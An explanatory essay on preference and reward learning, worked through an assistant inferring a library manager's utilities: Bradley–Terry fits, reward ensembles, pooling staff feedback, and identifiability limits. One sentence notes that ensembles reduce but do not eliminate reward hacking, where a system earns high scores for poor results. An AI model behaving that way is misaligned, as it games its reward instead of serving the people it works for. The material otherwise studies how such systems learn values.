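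H1 becomes more probable because her answer is more likely if H1 is true than if it is false, although even under H1 the answer had only a 50% chance. Her real weights could be (1, −2), but the assistant would never discover this because that pair is not on its list.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to detect such gaps that also works when a person replies in ordinary sentences. The program prompts a language model to play a person with each candidate goal in turn, and calculates the probability the model assigns to what the user actually said. "My staff are worn out" would be more probable from someone with H1's weights than from someone with H2's. The candidates also include a person with no stated goal. When that candidate makes the user's words most probable, the program prompts the language model for new goals to add to the list.

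Ma and colleagues object that Bradley–Terry-type choice models ignore how biased and short-sighted people can be. Their replacement depends on how well a language model imitates people. They tested it with users simulated by language models, so the tests could not show how well the model imitates real people.

### From utilities to a proposal

The assistant is considering two goals for next month. Goal A is to open on more evenings, and goal B is to run an email campaign for lapsed members. Its outcome model estimates that goal A will lead to (4, 3) with probability 0.8 and to (0, 3) otherwise. The second number is 3 in both cases because the staff work the extra hours whether or not anyone comes. The model estimates that goal B will lead to (2, 0.5) or (0, 0.5) with equal probability.

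If H1 is true, the expected utility of evening opening is 0.8 × (4 − 3) + 0.2 × (0 − 3) = 0.2. The other figures are calculated the same way, and the last column is the average across the two hypotheses, weighted by 0.75 and 0.25.

| Goal | Expected utility under H1 | Expected utility under H2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evening opening | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| B: email campaign | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

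The assistant should propose evening opening, even though the email campaign is better under the hypothesis it considers more likely. If it had kept only its best guess, H1, it would have proposed the campaign. Evening opening is slightly worse than the campaign if Ruth cares a lot about overtime and much better if she doesn't, and only a system that remembers its uncertainty can take that into account. (A rule that guarded against the worst case would pick the campaign.)

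The campaign ranks first once H1's probability passes 0.85. One more answer as informative as the first would raise that probability to 0.90, so the assistant has good reason to ask another question before it proposes anything. The question has to be different, because Ruth would probably repeat her answer if asked about March and May again, and Bradley–Terry would wrongly count the repeat as new evidence.

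The noise parameter β matters as much as the extra question. At β = 3, which assumes that Ruth answers very reliably, her one answer raises the probability of H1 to 0.98 and the assistant proposes the campaign. At β = 0.2, it raises the probability only to 0.54 and the assistant proposes evening opening by a wide margin. The proposal therefore depends on an assumption about how reliably she answers, and her one answer is no evidence for that assumption.

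*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both such a parameter and the preferences from the choices. The subjects were language models playing characters with set priorities, such as concern for the environment, in three games where private gain conflicted with the common good. Besides random error, the model allows for agents that discount the future, look only one step ahead or repeat their last move. Without those allowances, poor planning could look like selfishness. The joint model predicted unseen choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning.

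Abels and colleagues also gave the same agents standard preference tests, and the results did not consistently predict what the agents did in the games. If people are similar, Ruth's answers to simple questions about trade-offs will be a poor guide to what she wants when several concerns conflict. But that is a guess from the behaviour of language models, whose choices can change with the wording of a task.

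### Keeping execution apart from preference

Suppose the assistant runs the email campaign after all and sends a broken link. Nobody comes, and the staff spend five hours of overtime answering complaints. Ruth says she would rather have had an ordinary month.

Ruth has no objection to email campaigns. She disliked the outcome (0, 0.5), which happened because the assistant did the job badly. A system that kept one score for each goal would still lower its score for email campaigns, and might never suggest another.

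With a separate outcome model, the assistant can use the feedback to update its beliefs about outcomes and about her values separately. For the utility, it records that she preferred (0, 0) to (0, 0.5). It learns very little about her values from a month in which nothing went right, because H1 and H2 gave that answer similar probabilities, 0.62 and 0.52. The probability of H1 therefore rises only from 0.75 to 0.78.

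The failure has a larger effect on the outcome model. If the campaign's 50% chance of success came from two successes and two failures elsewhere, a third failure lowers it to 40%, and the campaign's expected utility falls to 0.39. Once the assistant finds and fixes the broken link, it can discount that failure, which returns the chance of success to 50% and the expected utility to 0.59. The learned utility stays the same throughout.

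A person's own verdict can also mix the two. If the assistant asks Ruth about a scheme after only a month, she will judge partly by how she expects it to continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build this into the choice model. They score an unfinished course of events as the sum of two parts:

score = rewards so far + V(where things stand now)

V is the value the person expects from then on, and the model allows her expectation to be wrong. The system fits the rewards and V together, then keeps the rewards as its estimate of what she wants. Two simpler models give wrong estimates of the rewards. One includes only the rewards so far, so it counts her hopes for the scheme as enjoyment of its first month. The other assumes that her expectations are correct, so it counts any mistake in them as an odd preference.

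Marklund and Van Roy prove that their approach recovers the right preferences under two assumptions. The first is that the person's preferences over complete futures follow some reward function. The second is that she prefers one unfinished course of events to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it, whether or not that future would actually follow.

They also ran a simulation with two artificial people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid at one edge and reappear at the opposite edge. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons, far more than anyone will answer about a library.

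The expectations cancel out when both courses end in the same state, and in the simulation this made learning faster. March and May meet that condition if the library returned to its normal routine after both the book sale and the exhibition. This is another reason to ask about finished outcomes.

### Reward models and ensembles

Real weights can take any value, so a program can't list every possibility as the assistant did with H1 and H2. It usually searches for the weights that minimise a loss, a measure of how badly they explain the answers:

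L = − Σ log σ(u(preferred outcome) − u(other outcome))

The sum runs over all the comparisons. Ruth's preference for March adds 0.69 to the loss under H1 and 1.78 under H2. The program starts with some weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A person who ranks several outcomes at once provides a comparison for every pair (Stanford slides), so a ranking of four months would give the assistant six comparisons.

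Suppose the program starts at H2's weights, (1, −0.2). May had two more units of visits than March and two more units of overtime, so the first adjustment lowers both weights by the same amount. This comparison doesn't show whether Ruth cares more about overtime than the starting weights imply or less about visits. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of Bradley–Terry training, because the label records which option won but not why. The program needs many comparisons with different mixtures of features to separate the two explanations.

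With so little data, the loss also has no minimum. It keeps falling as the weights grow, because larger weights push the predicted probability that March wins closer to 1. Developers therefore add a penalty for large weights. According to work reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the method finds the true parameters when there are plenty of answers and people choose as Bradley–Terry assumes.

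A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, often a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The network can take a written account of an outcome as input, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. The loss is the same as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression (a standard statistical method for yes-or-no data) on differences in reward, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. If one outcome scores 7 and another 5, only the difference of 2 is meaningful.

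Developers can track uncertainty by training an ensemble, which is several networks that start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. Where the networks' scores differ widely, the data leave the right score uncertain. Suppose three of four networks had learned something like H1 and the fourth something like H2. They would score evening opening at 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.6. The average is 0.80, as in the worked example, and the wide spread is a sign that the assistant should ask about overtime. The networks can still all give similar wrong scores, because they learn from similar data. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites work which found that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, where a system earns high scores for poor results.

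Bradley–Terry is still the most common basis for training reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The main alternative in recent work is the rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score each answer. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) compares rubric-based models with Skywork and ArmoRM, two Bradley–Terry models trained on human comparisons. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) was trained to match the median of several larger models' scores on each criterion.

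A rubric is a kind of utility function, with criteria as features and points as weights. But the rubric's writer, often another language model, sets the weights. *Rubricon* (2026) generated rubrics automatically and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions. It then graded the model's answers to 500 other questions against expert-written rubrics, and reports that the generated rubrics provided a useful training signal. This evaluation measured agreement with experts about what a good answer contains, and nobody checked how patients fared after following the advice.

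### Fitting one person with help from others

A reward model for Ruth alone would typically need thousands of comparisons. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) reduce this to a handful. They train a network on many people's choices to find features that people tend to care about, then fit only the weights on those features for each new person. With the features fixed, the fit is as simple as the one for visits and overtime.

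Their program also chooses its questions. Each time, it looks for the pair of answers for which the still-plausible weights give the most widely differing estimates of the size of her preference. With this strategy, 15 answers were as informative as more than 40 answers to random questions.

In a test of the method, 28 volunteers each chose between pairs of chatbot answers 15 times while the program learned their weights. Each then chose 15 more times between an ordinary answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version tailored to those weights. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

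The result is encouraging because it suggests that a person has to answer only a few questions. But the features came from language models simulating users with different tastes, such as a preference for short or formal responses. People also judged the responses as soon as they had read them. We don't yet know whether a similar set of shared features exists for outcomes, so that other managers' views on overtime would help predict Ruth's.

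Fifteen answers still leave plenty of doubt about anyone's weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each person by a probability distribution and adjust Bradley–Terry accordingly:

P(a preferred to b) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

Here m is the average of the possible differences in utility and s² is their variance. Before Ruth compared March with May, the difference was either 0 or −1.6 with equal probability, so m is −0.8 and s² is 0.64. The formula gives a probability of 0.33 that she prefers March, which matches the average of the probabilities for the two differences, 0.50 and 0.168. Plain Bradley–Terry, which uses only m, gives 0.31. As the variance grows, the prediction moves towards 0.5, and the program adjusts its estimates less in response to people whose preferences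 are still uncertain. On three benchmarks, the method predicted people's choices better than every alternative the researchers tried, including the one from Shenfeld and colleagues.

### Pooling several people's feedback

Ruth's staff also have views about evening opening. If the assistant fits a single utility function to feedback from all of them, it has to combine their preferences, even if no one has decided how.

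*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but that the system has no data on. It gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students on low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer students a great deal.

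The same thing can happen with ten members of staff. Suppose eight of them like evening opening a little, with a utility of 1 compared with the present hours, and two have small children and hate it, with a utility of −10. The average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the staff would be worse off overall. The assistant is told only that 80% of the answers favour evening opening. Bradley–Terry treats those answers as coming from one person with a moderate preference, and gives evening opening a utility 1.39 higher than the present hours.

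Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The result can be strange when there are more than two options. Suppose the ten staff compare three plans for longer hours:

- Six prefer Thursday to Saturday and Saturday to Sunday.
- Four prefer Saturday to Sunday and Sunday to Thursday.

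Thursday wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. Saturday wins 40% against Thursday and 100% against Sunday, an average of 70%. The fitted utility therefore ranks Saturday first, although most of the staff prefer Thursday. If the assistant had never asked about Sunday, Thursday would have come first. The six who prefer Thursday could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer Sunday to Saturday, which would lower Saturday's average to 40%.

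Pooling is harmless if people's departures from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every option, because the fitted utility then ranks the options as the average would. Small random errors can meet that condition, but a plan that divides people much more sharply than the others does not. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the average in every case.

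As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each option. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had looked for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the data given to the program didn't show which. One version of the program estimated that the answers themselves, rather than hidden context, accounted for 0.89 of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the mixture. The lower share for the mixture indicated that the data lacked relevant context.

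They then tried the learned utilities on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, one version of their method cut this to 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

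For Ruth's staff, the same method might show a wide range of utilities for evening opening, and the assistant could then look for the people who object. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, which would shrink as Ruth's answers made the assistant more certain of her weights, this spread would remain however many answers the staff gave, because they disagree with each other. Hidden context can also affect one person's answers. If Ruth minds overtime more during the school holidays, for example, the assistant can add the time of year as a feature.

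*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) avoids pooling by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model for each user and keeping them all. Ruth's assistant could do the same for her staff, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's utility when it picks a goal.

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that this question may have no satisfactory answer. He cites proofs from population ethics that no complete ranking of outcomes can respect certain widely shared intuitions.

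1. Make them slightly happier and add a large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone already there is better off and the newcomers have lives worth having, so the result is no worse.
2. Share welfare out equally, at a level just above the newcomers'. If there are enough newcomers, someone who dislikes inequality will consider this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone's welfare a little, though it remains very low. This is better still.

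So the final population is better than the very happy one at the start. This contradicts another belief most people hold, that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

Eckersley thinks learning from feedback doesn't remove the conflict, because the same intuitions will guide people when they compare outcomes in pairs. Their answers can then form a cycle. If Ruth prefers plan 2 to plan 1, plan 3 to plan 2, and plan 1 to plan 3, the Bradley–Terry model fits her answers best when all three plans have equal utility. The assistant would then treat her as indifferent between the plans, even though her intuitions about them conflict.

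Eckersley recommends that a system in this position represent the uncertainty, either by marking some pairs of outcomes as incomparable or by assigning probabilities to the possible rankings. He proves that a system that marks pairs as incomparable must mark at least two in any circle of preferences. If the assistant drops only Ruth's preference for plan 1 over plan 3, her other two answers still imply that plan 3 is better than plan 1.

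This proof does not apply directly to longer library hours, which do not raise questions about who should exist. The broader worry still applies, because there may be no fixed rate at which readers' access makes up for the staff's evenings. Eckersley admits it is hard to say what a system should do when it cannot rank its options, and lists possibilities such as doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a person. An assistant that proposes goals has to ask a person anyway, so it can show Ruth two plans, tell her who would gain or lose under each, and leave the comparison to her.

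## Finding what the feedback leaves undetermined

Ruth's assistant is still unsure how much she minds overtime. More answers would usually help, but some kinds of uncertainty remain however many she gives. Suppose she had compared only months in which her staff worked 5 hours of overtime for every 100 extra visits. The weights (1, −1) and (0.6, −0.2) both give such a month a utility of 0.5 per 100 extra visits, so they predict all her answers equally well.

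The weights (1, −1) and (0.6, −0.2) lead to different proposals. If evening opening succeeds, its outcome (4, 3) has a utility of 1 under the first weights and 1.8 under the second. A successful email campaign, with outcome (2, 0.5), has utilities of 1.5 and 1.1. The assistant should propose the campaign under the first weights and evening opening under the second, but asking about more months of the same kind won't tell it which weights are right.

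A utility function is identifiable from some kind of feedback if unlimited feedback of that kind would determine the true function. Ruth's is not identifiable from these months, but it would be if she also compared a month like March, which had extra visits and no overtime.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. The paper represents a kind of feedback as a function f that takes a reward function and returns all the data that a person with that reward function would produce. Reward functions that lead to the same data form a group, and a learning program can at best find the group that contains the person's reward function.

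They represent the intended use as another function, g, which returns whatever the system needs to know, such as the best goal to propose. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions in a group give the same result in use:

if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For the months with 5 hours of overtime per 100 visits, the two pairs of weights have the same f but a different g. If every goal the assistant could propose also needed 5 hours per 100 visits, both pairs would lead to the same proposals, and the assistant could safely use either. More processing can't remove harmful ambiguity, because anything the assistant computes from the data has the same ambiguity.

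### Three changes that feedback can miss

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The weights (2, −2) rank all goals the same way as (1, −1), so scaling is harmless when the assistant only has to pick the best goal for Ruth. It matters if the assistant has to weigh her utility against a colleague's, or against the nuisance of asking her another question.

Potential shaping adds a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes it back on leaving:

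R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before an action a, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any rule that assigns a number to each situation. Suppose Ruth puts up posters one month, which scores −1, and holds a book sale the next, which scores 10. With γ = 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Now let Φ be 5 when the posters are up and 0 otherwise. Putting them up then scores −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, the sale scores 10 − 5 = 5, and the total is still 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.

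The new function rewards posters for their own sake, although they are only a means to an end. This never changes which course of action is best over the long run, but it is a problem if the assistant scores a plan after one month, because the posters then appear to be worth 3.5 rather than −1.

Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their probability-weighted average the same. In the worked example with the weights (1, −1), evening opening had a utility of 1 if people came (probability 0.8) and −3 if nobody did, for an expected utility of 0.2. A function that assigns 0 to busy evenings and 1 to empty ones has the same expected utility, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Both functions are consistent with Ruth's decision to open the library in the evening, but the second implies that she prefers it empty.

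### Why a good fit can fail somewhere else

In winter, the chance that anyone comes in the evening might fall to 0.5. The expected utility of evening opening is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so Ruth would rather close at 5. The mistaken function gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An assistant using it would have made the right proposal in autumn. In winter, it would favour evening opening more strongly the less likely anyone was to come.

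Skalse and colleagues prove that when feedback leaves redistribution open, you can choose any expected rewards for the actions whose odds have changed, and some reward function will imply them while still fitting the feedback perfectly in the original environment. The proof relies on reward functions that can score the same result differently depending on which action led to it. The assistant's utility function scores only outcomes, which gives it some protection. If Ruth also chose among plans with different odds of the same busy and empty evenings, her choices would expose the mistake.

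Comparisons of finished outcomes protect it even better, because she can say directly that she prefers a busy evening to an empty one. The table shows what unlimited feedback of each of several kinds leaves undetermined in a single environment. The rows on noisy comparisons and noisy behaviour assume that the system knows the noise parameter β.

| Feedback | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of events, however short | Rewards for impossible events |
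| Noisy comparisons of full courses of events | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point; rewards for events that cannot come about |
| Choices between gambles over full courses | The same, plus scaling |
| Error-free comparisons of full courses | The same, plus scaling and possibly more |
| Behaviour of someone who picks better actions more often | Potential shaping and redistribution |
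| Behaviour of someone who always picks the best actions | Every change that leaves the best actions the same |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. How often Ruth errs shows how much better one month is than the other, whereas someone who never erred would pick the better month every time, however small the gap. Error-free comparisons therefore reveal only a ranking, which was not enough to choose proposals for Dana and Sam. The extra information depends on Ruth's errors following the assumed formula exactly, which is unlikely.

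The entries about impossible events also matter more for a system that proposes goals than for one that carries them out, because a new goal, such as sharing a building with the school, can lead to outcomes that were impossible when the assistant collected its feedback.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these results assume that the system knows how people turn their preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if it has to learn that as well. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour π, mistakes included:

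p(R) = π

The system observes π and must infer p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows π completely, so it can already predict what the person would do in any situation.

Even then, the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function R, because there is a planner that produces π whatever R is. So for any course of action the system takes, there is a compatible reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

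People usually try to solve such problems with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that the principle doesn't help. Suppose Ruth prefers late Thursdays to Saturdays, and Saturdays to no change. The numbers in the table are utilities.

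| Explanation | Late Thursdays | Saturdays | No change | How Ruth chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 3 | 1 | 0 | Picks what she values most |
| Opposite | −3 | −1 | 0 | Picks what she values least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit that produces these choices |

All three explanations predict the same choices. The opposite explanation is almost as short as the sensible one, because adding two minus signs to the program turns one into the other. The indifferent explanation is little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is among the shortest possible.

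The true explanation is probably longer than either, because people's mistakes are complicated to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and their results on simplicity also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

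The assistant's own choice model has the same gap. Bradley–Terry gives every answer the same probability with utilities u and β = 1 as with utilities −u and β = −1. Developers make β positive, which assumes that Ruth tends to choose what she prefers. Her answers can't confirm this, because the opposite assumption, combined with reversed utilities, predicts them equally well.

Two opposite utilities can also fit the same choice even when the person chooses sensibly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one possible pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Winning has exactly opposite values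 under these two utilities, but calling is sensible under both, given what she believes about Bob's cards in each case. Watching her play when she knew his cards would help, but only if we assume that she then plays sensibly.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People often agree when they guess one another's preferences, so a few assumptions about human error might be enough in practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann hope. They conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, and that researchers should look for the smallest set that would let a system infer the rest.

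The reply works well against the opposite utility in the table, because hardly anyone would doubt that Ruth usually picks what she prefers. It works less well when both explanations are believable. For example, if she treats overtime as a serious drawback, she may care about her staff's evenings, or she may remember 20 hours of overtime as 30.

Some evidence suggests that assumptions about people's errors can help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work which found that a system can sometimes infer rewards better from systematically irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, provided it models the irrationality. This is plausible because a person's mistakes can reveal how much she thinks is at stake, which is also why noisy comparisons are informative. But *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out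 that the model of the mistakes has to be correct, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites studies in which inference was very sensitive to errors in the model.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an observer could discover the right model by watching. In the paper's mathematical model, a person repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and updates her beliefs based on the results as she perceives them. Her probability of picking an option equals the probability she currently assigns to that option being the best, a rule known as Thompson sampling. The observer sees her choices but not the results.

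Suppose Ruth chooses each week between a talk and a film night. In one case, talks succeed 80% of the time and film nights 60%, and she perceives every result correctly. In the other, talks succeed 60% of the time and film nights 20%, but she mistakes half of all failures for successes. Talks then seem to her to succeed at a rate of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and film nights at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If she starts with the same beliefs in both cases, any given sequence of choices is as likely in one case as in the other, so her choices give an observer no evidence about which case is true, even after a thousand weeks.

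Unlike this observer, Ruth's assistant can read the visitor counts, which would distinguish the two cases if they measure what she means by success. The theorem is more of a concern for things the assistant can't measure, such as whether people enjoyed the film.

Confirmation bias is different because the surer someone is that an option is good, the more of its failures she overlooks. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person has some chance of settling permanently on a worse option. They also show that an observer can detect the bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone who has confirmation bias and was already confident keeps choosing it. For any chosen error rate, a finite number of failures is enough.

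This test does not work for every bias. If Ruth recognises every failure but overlooks some successes, she reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased person would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could ever reveal confirmation bias. An assistant also should not sabotage film nights to see what Ruth does. It might get similar evidence with much less disruption by showing her the attendance figures and asking whether she still wants to continue.

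Another approach, proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference*, is to learn the choice model from cases where the system already knows what the person wants. The assistant could watch Ruth plan a rota when her only aim is to minimise total hours, and record her mistakes. It would then have to assume that she makes similar mistakes when judging evening opening. Researchers can instead teach people to choose in the way the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that this shifted people's stated preferences towards the model they were taught. Their answers become easier to interpret, but someone who has learned a rule for answering may be applying the rule rather than reporting what she wants.

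On this evidence, modest assumptions are usually enough to determine the direction of a preference, but often not its strength. Proposals depend on both, which is why changing the assumed β could change whether the system proposes evening opening or the email campaign.

### People who are still learning what they like

Ruth may not know yet whether film nights suit her library, so her early choices will include experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer in this situation, where the person learns from the rewards she receives and the observer sees only her actions.

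They first assume only that, as she learns, her regret grows more slowly than time. Regret is the total reward she has missed by not always choosing the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret after T weeks is at most √T, she misses at most 10 in the first 100 weeks, an average of at most 0.1 a week, and this limit on the average keeps falling as T grows.

The observer can learn which option is best from such a person by assuming each week that it is the one she chose the week before. An assistant that followed this rule would have at most 1 more regret than she does, or at most 11 over the 100 weeks.

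No method can guarantee anything more about her preferences. Suppose there are three kinds of event and Ruth books a talk every week. Her rewards for the three could be (1, 0, 0), meaning she values only talks, or (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), meaning she likes them all equally. She has no regret in either case. No method can tell these cases apart from her choices, so in at least one of them the error in its estimates stays large forever.

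This is awkward for a system that proposes goals, because it can learn what Ruth would do anyway but needs to know how she values the alternatives. Someone who quickly finds her favourite and sticks to it gives the least information about the other options.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a much better result by assuming that she keeps choosing worse options now and then. They suppose that she picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times her current estimate of its reward, and that her estimates approach the truth over time. The observer can then convert the frequencies of her choices into differences in reward:

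R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(frequency of a / frequency of b)

If Ruth books talks 60% of the time, film nights 30% and concerts 10%, and β = 1, talks are worth ln 2 = 0.69 more than film nights, and film nights are worth ln 3 = 1.10 more than concerts. Her early misjudgements affect these frequencies, but less so as she makes more choices. If her own estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weaker when she rarely chooses one of them.

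| What the observer wants to learn | If her regret grows slowly | If she chooses in proportion to e^(β × estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Specific bound conjectured |
| Her choice probabilities under the noisy model | Impossible to guarantee | Specific bound conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Impossible to guarantee | Guaranteed up to a constant, given β |

The paper acknowledges that its noisy chooser is not a realistic model of human limitations, since the chooser's decisions eventually depend on perfectly accurate estimates. It also leaves open how much an observer would gain by acting rather than only watching. If Ruth always books talks, her choices don't show how she would compare a film night with a concert, but her assistant can ask her.

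### Narrowing the set of possible utilities

A system can reduce the ambiguity by combining kinds of feedback that leave different things undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two kinds contains all the information in the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They also say that within one environment most kinds leave similar ambiguities, so feedback from a different environment may help more than feedback of a different kind.

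*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of feedback by how many reward functions each leaves possible. After five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the set most, because each one implies that the demonstrated actions are at least as good as all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most. Even unlimited feedback left some ambiguity when it all came from one environment.

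Their program therefore first chooses environments that expose different gaps, then chooses feedback within them. This led to better decisions in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. The method is designed for a teacher who already knows the right reward function and wants to convey it, so it can't be used to find Ruth's weights. But it suggests that asking her about winter and summer, or about the main library and a branch, would be more useful than asking about ten similar autumn months.

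The remaining set can still include useless reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that a function which scores everything equally often fits the data. It therefore chooses a function that gives the largest gap in score between people's behaviour and some behaviour known to be much worse. Ruth could similarly describe a month she would certainly hate, such as one with 60 hours of overtime and no extra visitors. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses failures in a similar way and proves that the extra constraints shrink the set of reward functions compatible with people's preferences.

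Whatever Ruth's answers can't establish, the assistant has to assume, and it should record these assumptions beside the learned utility. In this case they include the following:

- Ruth tends to choose what she prefers, and β is about 1.
- She has seen the visitor and overtime figures before she answers.
- Visits and overtime are the only things that matter to her in these months.

The assistant can then change each assumption in turn and recalculate. Any assumption that alters the proposal when changed is worth asking Ruth about, and the rest are harmless here.

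### Choosing among the utilities that remain

Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set and choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest:

choice = the x that minimises max L(r, x), over all r that fit the feedback

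Here L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. When the system is choosing what to do, the loss is how far x falls short of the best option under r.

Suppose Ruth's answers show that her overtime weight is somewhere between −0.2 and −1, with 100 extra visits always worth 1. The expected utilities from the worked example give these losses:

| Goal | Loss if the weight is −1 | Loss if the weight is −0.2 | Largest loss |
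|---|---|---|---|
| Evening opening | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Email campaign | 0 | 2.6 − 0.9 = 1.7 | 1.7 |

The assistant should propose evening opening. Under a rule that maximizes guaranteed utility instead of minimizing possible loss, it would still propose the campaign.

Scaling the weights now matters because the rule compares losses across different utility functions. If the assistant had written the weights (1, −0.2) as (0.1, −0.02), the campaign's largest loss would be 0.17, and the rule would choose the campaign. Valuing 100 extra visits at 1 under every candidate utility function prevents this, but it is one more assumption to write down.

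The rule also ignores how probable each utility function is, so one far-fetched candidate can determine the choice. An assistant that trusts its probabilities can use a weighted average instead, which also favoured evening opening in the worked example. Both methods fail if the true function is missing from the set, which could happen if the assistant treats one of Ruth's mistaken answers as certain.

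The size of the largest loss is useful because it distinguishes trivial disagreements among the remaining functions from disastrous ones. The test from Skalse and colleagues returns only yes or no, so it can't make this distinction, but Lazzati and Metelli's measure can. They illustrate it with a simulated person, also called Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. Their program, Rob-ReL, has to estimate how much more she values a route that always turns right than one that always turns left.

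The true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, all consistent with Alice's preferences, left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. Rob-ReL chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked any compatible reward function could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Rob-ReL's actual error was only 0.19, but the range included zero, so the feedback did not determine which route Alice preferred. Rob-ReL could report that its answer was unreliable, whereas a method that kept a single reward function would have given a number without that warning.

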